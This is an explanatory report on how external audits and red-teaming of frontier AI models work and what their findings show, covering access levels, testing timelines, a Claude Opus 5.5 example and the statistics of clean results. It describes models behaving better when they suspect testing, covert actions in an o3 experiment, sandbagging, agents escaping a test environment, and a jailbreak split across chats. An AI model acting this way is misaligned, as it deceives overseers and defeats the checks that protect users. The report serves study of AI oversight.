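# Audit and red-team reports as evidence of AI safety before release

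## What audit and red-team reports are and how they enter a release decision

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour before release, and several of the largest now let government institutes, non-profit research groups and outside commercial firms do part of that work. Some of these groups try to get a model to help with a cyberattack, or watch whether it deceives the people it works for. Others attack the protections around it, or read the company's own safety analysis and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Part of what they write reaches the public, either on their own websites or in the *system card*, the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

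When a system card reports that outsiders tested the model, this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of work, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests that the science is too young for outside evaluations to certify a particular system as safe.

A report can support a specific claim about a specific system under stated conditions. For example, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the American non-profit METR, concludes that the AI agents then in use inside four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment" (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but lacked the means to make one highly robust. This conclusion specifies the systems, the period and the danger, and later evidence could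 show it to be wrong. Calling a model "safe" is less specific because it leaves open who will use the model, for what, and with which protections switched on, and a change in any of these can change whether the model is safe. The reports still have value. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Conrad Stosz, who chairs an association of evaluators, counts the results of such tests among the industry's best evidence on safety, but doubts that anyone can say at a given moment whether the tests suffice.

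The field has no settled vocabulary. In this report, a *developer* is the company that builds an AI system and decides on its release, and an *assessor* is an outside organisation, private or governmental, that tests the system or checks the developer's safety claims. In an *audit*, the assessor checks claims, systems or practices against stated criteria, using some non-public information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use a stricter definition that requires "deep, secure access", and conclude that auditing of this kind does not yet exist at the leading AI companies. *Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail or to defeat its *safeguards*, which are the training that makes a model refuse some requests, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the monitoring of its use. A *finding* is a specific weakness or behaviour that an assessor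 reports.

Assessors and developers sometimes use these terms differently. At UK AISI, "expert red teaming" includes specialists exploring what a model can do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "red teaming" only for stress tests of particular safeguards and calls the specialists' exploration "subject-matter expert probing". The question a piece of work was meant to answer is therefore a much better guide to its content than its label.

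### Six questions an assessor can ask

Tests of dangerous capability measure what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm, or what it could do on its own. Assessors try to draw out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing power or further training, a process called *elicitation*. UK AISI's methods include question sets that another AI model marks against experts' rubrics, exercises in which the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, and studies that compare how people perform with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. NPR reports that SecureBio, a biology non-profit, had four business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. A model with a high score can still be released, since the developer can make the public version decline such requests.

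Tests of behaviour look at what a model tends to do when it has the chance, which can differ from what it is able to do. A model that can write malware may never do so unasked, for example, and a much weaker model may lie about its work. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists one such test from July 2026, in which the organisation examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend) and compared it with other recent OpenAI models. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested, is a particular worry here because the model may behave well only during the test. For capability tests, the corresponding worry is *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance.

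Red-teaming of safeguards follows capability testing. If a model can give real help with a pathogen when its safeguards are off, red-teamers try to get the same help with the safeguards on. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by UK AISI and its American counterpart that found safety issues, which the developers then addressed before release.

Security assessment covers theft and tampering. The most valuable thing to protect is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. Some leading developers hire conventional security auditors to report under SOC 2, a general standard for a company's controls over the data it holds. Brundage and colleagues consider this kind of auditing mature, but find outside checks on the protection of weights, and on attacks specific to machine learning, far less developed. A SOC 2 report is therefore more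 useful to a customer asking about stored data than to a government asking whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model.

An assessor reviewing a developer's own risk report may run no tests. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this way, reading the company's methods, test results, deployment information and descriptions of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues place that review among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Such a review can show that a conclusion goes beyond its evidence, but it is poor at detecting badly run tests. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges that a review of methods cannot catch errors that emerge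 only when someone runs the test.

An audit of company practices examines the organisation, including systems that it never sells. METR's exercise of early 2026 comes closest to one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written-out reasoning, and shared non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI inside the company. METR tied the exercise to the companies rather than to any product launch and designed it to be repeated periodically. However, it covered only one danger and did not assess management or culture. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that they knew of no explicit outside assessment of any frontier company's safety culture.

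### From training to system card

During training, the developer saves versions of the model, called *checkpoints*, and its own staff test them as training proceeds. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic is still done in-house. The Frontier Model Forum describes the internal procedure in two stages. Staff first measure whether the model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability, such as substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the *residual risk*, the risk that remains with fixes and safeguards in place, is acceptable for further training or release.

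Assessors can enter at either stage, but they have usually entered late. Early access has mostly meant a short period with a nearly finished model, and Brundage and colleagues found that it rarely began more than a few weeks before launch. There are exceptions. OpenAI stated in its answers to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Most assessors have *black-box* access, so they see only the model's outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the model's reasoning, and *white-box* access includes the weights and internal workings.

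UK AISI arranges its testing in tiers, so that results from quick tests can prompt longer ones. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A worrying result leads to another one to two weeks of manual work, in which staff tailor the elicitation to the model and devise new attacks. Full red-teaming by experts, or a study with human participants, can take several weeks more. If the automated tests miss a problem, the longer tests might never be run. The institute calls this tiered approach an ideal end state and does not settle how far a result from the quicker tests can substitute for one from the longer tests.

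Developers also use outside assessors for different purposes, and the Frontier Model Forum separates three. In confirmation, an assessor checks the developer's own work by rerunning tests, reviewing methods, or examining the *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In robustness assessment, the assessor applies methods of its own choosing. In supplementation, the assessor provides expertise or extra labor, and the Forum describes this work as less concerned with evaluating safety claims. A system card can truthfully describe all three as external testing, although only confirmation and robustness assessment check the developer's claims.

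The release of gpt-oss, a set of OpenAI models with public weights, is an example of confirmation. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to reach a high level of biological or cyber capability. Few outside organisations had the infrastructure to repeat the experiment, so over several weeks OpenAI shared its methods and results with assessors and asked for recommendations. It changed the final retraining procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the rest. This review was better documented than most outside reviews, but the assessors were still reviewing experiments that OpenAI had run itself.

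After the assessor reports its findings, the developer may retrain the model, tighten a filter or restrict who gets access. The assessor may then run a *retest*, which repeats the original test and variants of it. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before the release decision.

The developer makes the release decision. Outside results inform it, but no assessor can veto it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 card for GPT-6.2, in which the company writes that "we determined" that both versions of the model meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The thresholds come from OpenAI's own framework, and OpenAI chose the safeguards with which it released the models despite that finding. Outsiders can't easily see how test results affect such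 a decision. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses its own safety evaluations when it decides whether a model is ready, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

The developer writes the system card, which comes last. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows about fifty pages on alignment (whether the model acts as its developer intends) and monitorability (whether overseers can detect when it does not). About four of those pages cover outside evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo Research. An assessor's own report, where one exists, is usually a better source for methods and conditions.

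### The main assessors

Two government bodies do much of the testing before release. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. It focuses on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomous systems, effects on society, and the strength of safeguards, and it publishes more about its methods than other governments do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has far fewer resources but also tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic before launch.

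Among the private organisations, METR mostly studies how far AI agents can work on their own, for instance by measuring the length of task a model can complete, and it increasingly reviews developers' risk reports. Apollo Research specialises in deception and scheming, and SecureBio covers biology. Transluce is known for white-box work. Its current project, described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, is a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in how it is marked).

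The specialist firms include Irregular, which works on cybersecurity, and Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which try to break safeguards. Goodfire sells tools for examining the inside of a model. Its work at OpenAI is close to supplementation, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole field has perhaps a few hundred dedicated full-time staff.

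### From occasional tests to a public commitment

Outside testing of this kind dates from 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. A year later, critics complained that developers hardly used outside evaluators. METR seemed to have had no special access since, and the critics could find only one recent case of a developer sharing an unreleased model with an evaluator, Google DeepMind's with UK AISI, which looked minimal to them. Google had also given outside groups some weeks of black-box access to Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn off its safety filters, but such access was still far from routine. Access widened in 2025, and that December eight organisations, including METR and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. In one of the incidents that followed in 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test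 environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That September, Anthropic announced an *embedded assessment* by the consulting firm Accenture, in which outside staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training as well as before launch, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026), and six companies signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Critics cited in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found the terms narrower than the employee-like access OpenAI's chief executive had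 promised.

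## Checking what was tested: the version, the access and the time allowed

Before looking at any score, a reader of an assessor's report needs to know what the assessor examined. One model name can cover several checkpoints, with different protections, tools and amounts of computing power, and a result for one combination may not hold for another. Seven questions cover most of it:

- Which checkpoint did the assessor test? In May 2026, a month after the first launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI published results for a newer checkpoint. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it completed Cooling Tower, one of the institute's simulated hacking targets, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before.
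- Which safeguards were on? With safeguards off, a test measures what an attacker could get after defeating them or stealing the weights. With safeguards on, it measures what a customer could get. When Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers, it meant the model without its safeguards.
- Which tools and how much computing power did the model have? A model that can run code usually achieves more than one that can only write text, and a poor *harness* (the software that connects a model to its tools) can hide ability. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a setup guide for its own Codex harness.
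- What could the assessor see? In the same evaluation METR could read the model's raw *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. An assessor without this sees only the answers.
- How many days did the assessor have, and how close to launch? An assessor who reports two days before launch leaves the developer little time to repair anything.
- Which risks did the assessor look for? A biology test provides no evidence about deception.
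- What did the assessor leave out? Some assessors list this themselves. In its summary on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) notes that it did not try to assess the model's alignment or to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

### Four errors of generalisation

An assessor can be right about what it tested while readers draw the wrong conclusion about the whole company or product. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen.

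An audit may test only a developer's most visible or best-behaved model. The developer has many others at any time, including research models, previews for partners, versions tuned for one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Leaving out unreleased models can affect estimates of how fast a company's models are improving. In the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic put the recent pace at 1.7 times the earlier one. METR, which reviewed the company's internal data that autumn, estimated 1.9. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released. The gap is small compared with METR's margin of error (1.5 to 2.8), but thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the internal models rule out an interpretation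 that the public models alone allow, in which progress was steady except for a single jump at Mythos.

A milder case is GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with far more computing power. OpenAI tested Pro separately only where it thought the difference mattered. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi considers this fine in most cases. Skipping separate tests is least safe for dangerous capabilities, where extra computing power is one of the things that might push a model over a threshold.

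Another error is to overlook settings that change after the test. A developer can keep the same weights but alter the *system prompt* (its standing instructions to the model), loosen a filter, add a tool, or route some requests to another model. For example, UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and, after six hours of expert red-teaming, found a universal *jailbreak*, a method of getting past the model's safeguards across a whole range of requests. OpenAI said that it then fixed the problem, and that its own external red-teaming campaigns confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But UK AISI could not properly test that configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute's finding therefore applies to an earlier version of the safeguards, and the evidence for the launched version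 came from OpenAI and the red-teamers it had organised.

Parts that are safe on their own can also combine unsafely. If a model refuses to write a complete attack program, a user might still ask for a network scanner in one chat, a tool for running commands on remote machines in a second, and a script that deletes log entries in a third. Each request could pass as ordinary system administration, and a test that scores chats one at a time would record no failure. The same can happen when a developer places a well-behaved chat model inside an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls over several hours. Conversely, Brundage and colleagues point out that strong controls can keep the risk from a worrying model low. In Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent, which left out the extra safeguards used in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the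 comparison. The product that customers use includes a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). The refusal rate for the model alone is therefore a poor guide to the risk from the whole system, although it matters a lot if those safeguards fail.

The last error is to treat a secure product as evidence of a secure company. The public interface may have strong authentication, usage limits and abuse monitoring, while the servers that hold the weights and training code are much easier to enter. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the product's protections. Brundage and colleagues cite thefts of research from at least two frontier AI companies and suspect there have been more. The thieves took no model weights, as far as their account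 shows, but they did take material from behind the public interface, which a product test would not cover.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should focus on the company as a whole. Several of them work for organisations that could be hired to do this, and they accept that such audits are hard. The four errors are useful to a reader regardless, because each suggests a specific way to check how the tested system differs from the one in the claim.

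### What each level of access allows

"External testing" can mean anything from sending prompts to a public chatbot to retraining the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed. They then define three levels, AL1 to AL3, which describe what an assessor receives. (These are separate from the four assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues.)

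At AL1 the assessor has black-box access, sometimes including the chain of thought, and minimal information. This is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous or that a particular attack gets past a safeguard. If the developer also turns off the filters and supplies a *helpful-only* version, which is not trained to refuse requests, the assessor can estimate the upper limit of the model's capabilities. When a model fails a task, it is still hard to tell from outputs alone whether it lacked the ability or the assessor failed to draw it out. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 suitable for minor updates or low-risk models.

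AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information. The assessor might receive log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each possible next word. If a model answers a question correctly one time in five, an assessor with black-box access has to run the question many times to discover this, while log-probabilities can show it with much less noise. The information is as useful as the access, because an assessor who has the developer's internal results and details of its safeguards can look for what the developer missed and check some of its claims directly. Together they support a more confident estimate of the model's real ability. The paper suggests AL2 for releases with a significant jump in capability.

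At AL3 the assessor has white-box access and comprehensive information. It can read *activations* (the model's internal states as it works), use *gradients* (which show how small changes would alter the output) to search for attacks, and *fine-tune* the model (train it further). Fine-tuning can reveal a dangerous ability that safety training has hidden but not removed, so failing to find one at AL3 is stronger evidence that the model lacks it than the same result at a lower level. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 for step changes in capability and when the decision to release depends on the results. By that standard, assessors in many current evaluations should have far more access than they receive.

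The labels "black-box" and "grey-box" need care because people define them differently. Charnock and colleagues count the chain of thought as part of black-box access, while others treat it as internal information and call the same access grey-box. A list of what the evaluator had access to is more informative than either label. For example, METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol included the final checkpoint, the raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version of the model.

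Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, argues that black-box access will soon not be enough to support a claim that a model does not deceive its overseers. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes good behaviour in a test weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

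Apollo supports this with an experiment it ran with OpenAI on o3, in which researchers edited the model's reasoning as it worked. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An assessor with ordinary black-box access could not have run this experiment, because that access does not allow edits to the model's reasoning. Reading the reasoning may not be enough to detect evaluation awareness either. Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model stated.

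Apollo therefore asks for access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, activations, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also asks for *steering*, which means changing a model's internal states so that it treats a test as real use. Anthropic has done this in its own tests, and Apollo argues that when a developer's staff have relied on a method, outside assessors should get equivalent access.

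The o3 result is good evidence that a model's beliefs about being tested affect how it behaves, but weaker evidence for the whole list of demands. Charnock and colleagues class two of the demands, access to the chain of thought and to versions with fewer safeguards, as black-box access, so a developer could grant them without exposing the model's internals. Apollo's argument concerns deception and loss of control, so it applies less directly to tests of whether a model can explain a laboratory procedure, although sandbagging could affect those too. Apollo is paid to run deception tests and would benefit from deeper access. Its request for equal access still seems reasonable, because if a developer needed steering to trust its own results, outsiders probably need it too.

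Developers object to outside access mainly on security grounds. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, sets out seven kinds of risk. An outsider's access could let someone steal the model, reconstruct its capabilities, tamper with it or learn to bypass its safeguards. Sensitive material could also leak by accident, an intruder could steal an assessor's login, and access could outlast the project. The paper draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, and Google supported the work. It does not cover government regulators or open models.

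Some of these risks grow quickly with deeper access. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and architecture, and that a malicious assessor could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. An assessor that works for several developers might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Neither paper treats this as a reason to refuse access. An assessor can run some white-box methods through a controlled interface without holding the weights. The developer can issue accounts that expire, log every action, and keep the most sensitive documents in a room on its own premises. This takes staff time, and some of the more advanced technical measures are still too slow or awkward to use at scale. Security is therefore a better argument for controlling how an assessor works than for withholding white-box access altogether. Contracts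 also place limits on assessors.

### How long assessors have had

Developers do not always disclose how long outside testing lasted. The fullest public list is miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, compiled it from system cards and assessors' reports. miclchen then made spot checks and corrections, but refers readers to the original documents for verified figures. Future of Life Institute compared eight developers in 2025, partly from the companies' own survey answers, and gives the longest time any one assessor had. It found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. More recently, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although Anthropic had earlier given government testers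 systems at several stages of development.

| Model | Assessor | Time | Access or version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | METR | 6 days | Pre-release model | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | METR | About 1 week | Pre-release model | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini (2025) | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | Pre-release models | miclchen |
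| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Unnamed groups | Longest: over 3 and up to 5 weeks | Black-box, safety filters off | Future of Life Institute |
| Grok-4 (2025) | Unnamed groups | Longest: over 5 weeks | Helpful-only or base model | Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | 3 weeks | Pre-release checkpoints | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than 1 week | Pre-release snapshots | Charnock and colleagues |
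| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | METR | 2 weeks | Pre-release checkpoint | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | UK AISI | 8 days | Pre-release model | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | CAISI | 1 week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Pre-release model | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | Pre-release model | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | CAISI | 1 week | Pre-release model | miclchen |
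| GPT-5.5 (2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | SecureBio | 4 business days | Pre-release model | NPR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | UK AISI | None before release | None | eWeek |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | METR | 10 business days | API (software interface) | METR |

The two longest periods in the table come from developers' survey answers. The developers did not name the assessors, so outsiders have no report to compare the answers with. Among the named assessors, METR had the most time. It worked on GPT-5 for three weeks and first received a checkpoint four weeks before release. Under the AEF-1 standard, a set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations, a substantially new system often needs 20 business days or more, and the European Union's code of practice uses a similar figure. Most of the periods in the table are less than half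 that. Some count days of work and others count days of access, and an assessor that receives a model a week before launch may not have a full week to test it.

A short period can be enough to find a serious fault, as when UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours. But it leaves no time for most of the work that would make a clean result persuasive, such as designing tests for the particular model, fixing faulty ones and repeating those with unclear results. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. UK AISI had three working days with the same model, about enough for the automated tests in its first tier of testing.

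Late testing also leaves little time for repairs. METR gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before release. UK AISI began its eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 November, and Anthropic released the model on 24 November. In that time a developer could adjust a filter, but would struggle to retrain the model and have the assessor test it again without delaying the launch. Testing that finishes before public release can also come too late to address risks from internal use. Future of Life Institute records that outside testing of GPT-5 finished after OpenAI had deployed the model widely inside the company.

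### A worked example: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that outside evaluators, including METR and a firm called Frontier Design, tested the model before release. The next sentence describes Opus 5.5 as the strongest performer so far on Anthropic's "automated behavioral audit", its most comprehensive alignment test. A quick reader could take the outside testing as support for the alignment result. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lets readers sort the main claims by who produced the evidence.

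Only the claim about AI research has stated outside support. Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 is far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers, that its internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR had ten business days of API access and used five tasks, including a constrained contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5* reports that METR found moderate gains over the earlier Claude Fable 5.1, but also weaknesses on long tasks, which a human expert would probably avoid. METR thought full automation of AI research unlikely. This is useful support for the statement about replacing researchers, but METR called the evaluation preliminary, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

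The statement about the pace of development is harder to test through an API, because most of the evidence is inside the company. METR examined such evidence in a separate review of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It received scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, and conducted about 15 staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration.

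This does not directly contradict the system card. If the pace was 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is short of a doubling. The review also covered newer models. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. METR could examine the question much more closely in eleven weeks with internal data than in ten days with the model. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar point in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public version, so readers have to take more of the reviewers' conclusions on trust.

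Several other claims rest on Anthropic's own tests. The company treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the company's evaluations and kept several of the same weaknesses. The results on harmful requests, agents and *prompt injection* (hidden instructions in material that a model reads) also come from the company's evaluations, as does the alignment result in the announcement. METR stated that it did not assess alignment. For its judgement that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low", Anthropic refers to its own risk report of August 2026. It explained in an earlier system card that it had raised this rating from "very low" after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's tests may well be sound, but readers who rely on these claims are trusting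 the company to have run the tests properly and interpreted the results fairly.

In the summary, Anthropic writes that its cyber safeguards are about as robust as those on Fable 5.1 and that "we have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", but it doesn't state who looked, for how long or with what access. The body of the card may give these details, so their absence from the summary doesn't show that the claim is untested. It also matters which system the claim describes, because Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. An ordinary customer who asks for help with hacking will usually get the older model's answer, so the cyber scores for Opus 5.5 itself matter most for verified users with broader access and for anyone who gets around the rerouting. Frontier Design's contribution is also hard to assess, because the announcement names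 the firm but not the risks it examined.

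## What a finding, or the lack of one, shows about risk

Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Opus 5.5. That statement would be hard to interpret even with full details of the search, because failing to find a fault is a different kind of evidence from finding one. If an assessor gets a model to write a working attack program, and can do so again with the same version and safeguards, then the model can write that program, however many other requests it refuses. If the assessor tries 300 times and the model refuses every time, success is probably rare under those test conditions, but the next attempt might still succeed, and so might the first attempt by someone who words the request differently.

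*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies this with a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable a result is under one hypothesis with how probable it is under another. For example, the two hypotheses might be that a model can produce a certain harmful output under some method of asking, and that it can't under any. If the assessor's method reports a false success 5% of the time, a reproduced success is about 20 times as probable from a model with the ability as from one without it. A clean result has a ratio close to 1 when the output is rare, because a model that produces it once in a million attempts will almost always pass too.

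A single finding doesn't show how often the failure happens or how much harm would follow. It may also be a grading error, as when an automated grader marks a recipe as dangerous even though it wouldn't work. A finding is much stronger evidence if the assessor reproduced it and a specialist checked the output.

### Zero failures in 300 trials

How rare a failure must be after a clean test is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that each trial has the same unknown probability *p* of failure, and that the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. The model passes one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that probability to 5%:

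(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*, which Kaur traces to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%.

The bound means that if the true rate of harmful output were above 1%, a clean run of 300 would happen less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the rate is under 1%. The bound is also not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower end of the standard exact interval is always zero when no harmful output appears.

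A small failure rate can still produce many failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures in use. At a 1% failure rate, a million queries would produce about 10,000 failures. The table applies the exact formula to tests of different sizes that found no failures. Its last column gives the chance that a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass the whole test.

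| Trials, all clean | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 | 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 | 90% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | Close to zero |

AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. Even if a model passes every prompt, neither set is large enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 at the usual 5% significance level. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers unsafe outputs that appear about once in a million responses, which testing on a normal budget would almost never reveal.

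Kaur uses the same arithmetic to defend benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, the higher rate would produce about five failures on average in 520 trials, so seeing none shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Even a single failure would favour the lower rate, because the higher rate predicts more. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. A benchmark of this size can therefore support a claim about common failures, such as rude or mildly harmful answers, but gives very little support to a claim about rare catastrophic ones.

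For very rare failures, a bigger test of the same kind may never be practical. Kaur calculates that when a failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result from 100,000 independent trials shifts the odds between that rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two. She doesn't claim that the rates at which models help with biological or nuclear weapons are this low, since nobody has good measurements of them. If they are, the case for safety has to come from other evidence.

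Readers often can't do these calculations themselves. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one result for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials.

### Similar trials and adaptive attackers

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but 300 prompts may be twelve requests rewritten in 25 ways each. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse most of the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* measures how closely results within a group agree. With groups of 25 and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 300 prompts count as about 88 and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. If all the prompts in each group gave the same result, they would count as twelve and the bound would be 22%.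 Kaur describes the correction as a first approximation, but any positive correlation makes a clean result weaker evidence.

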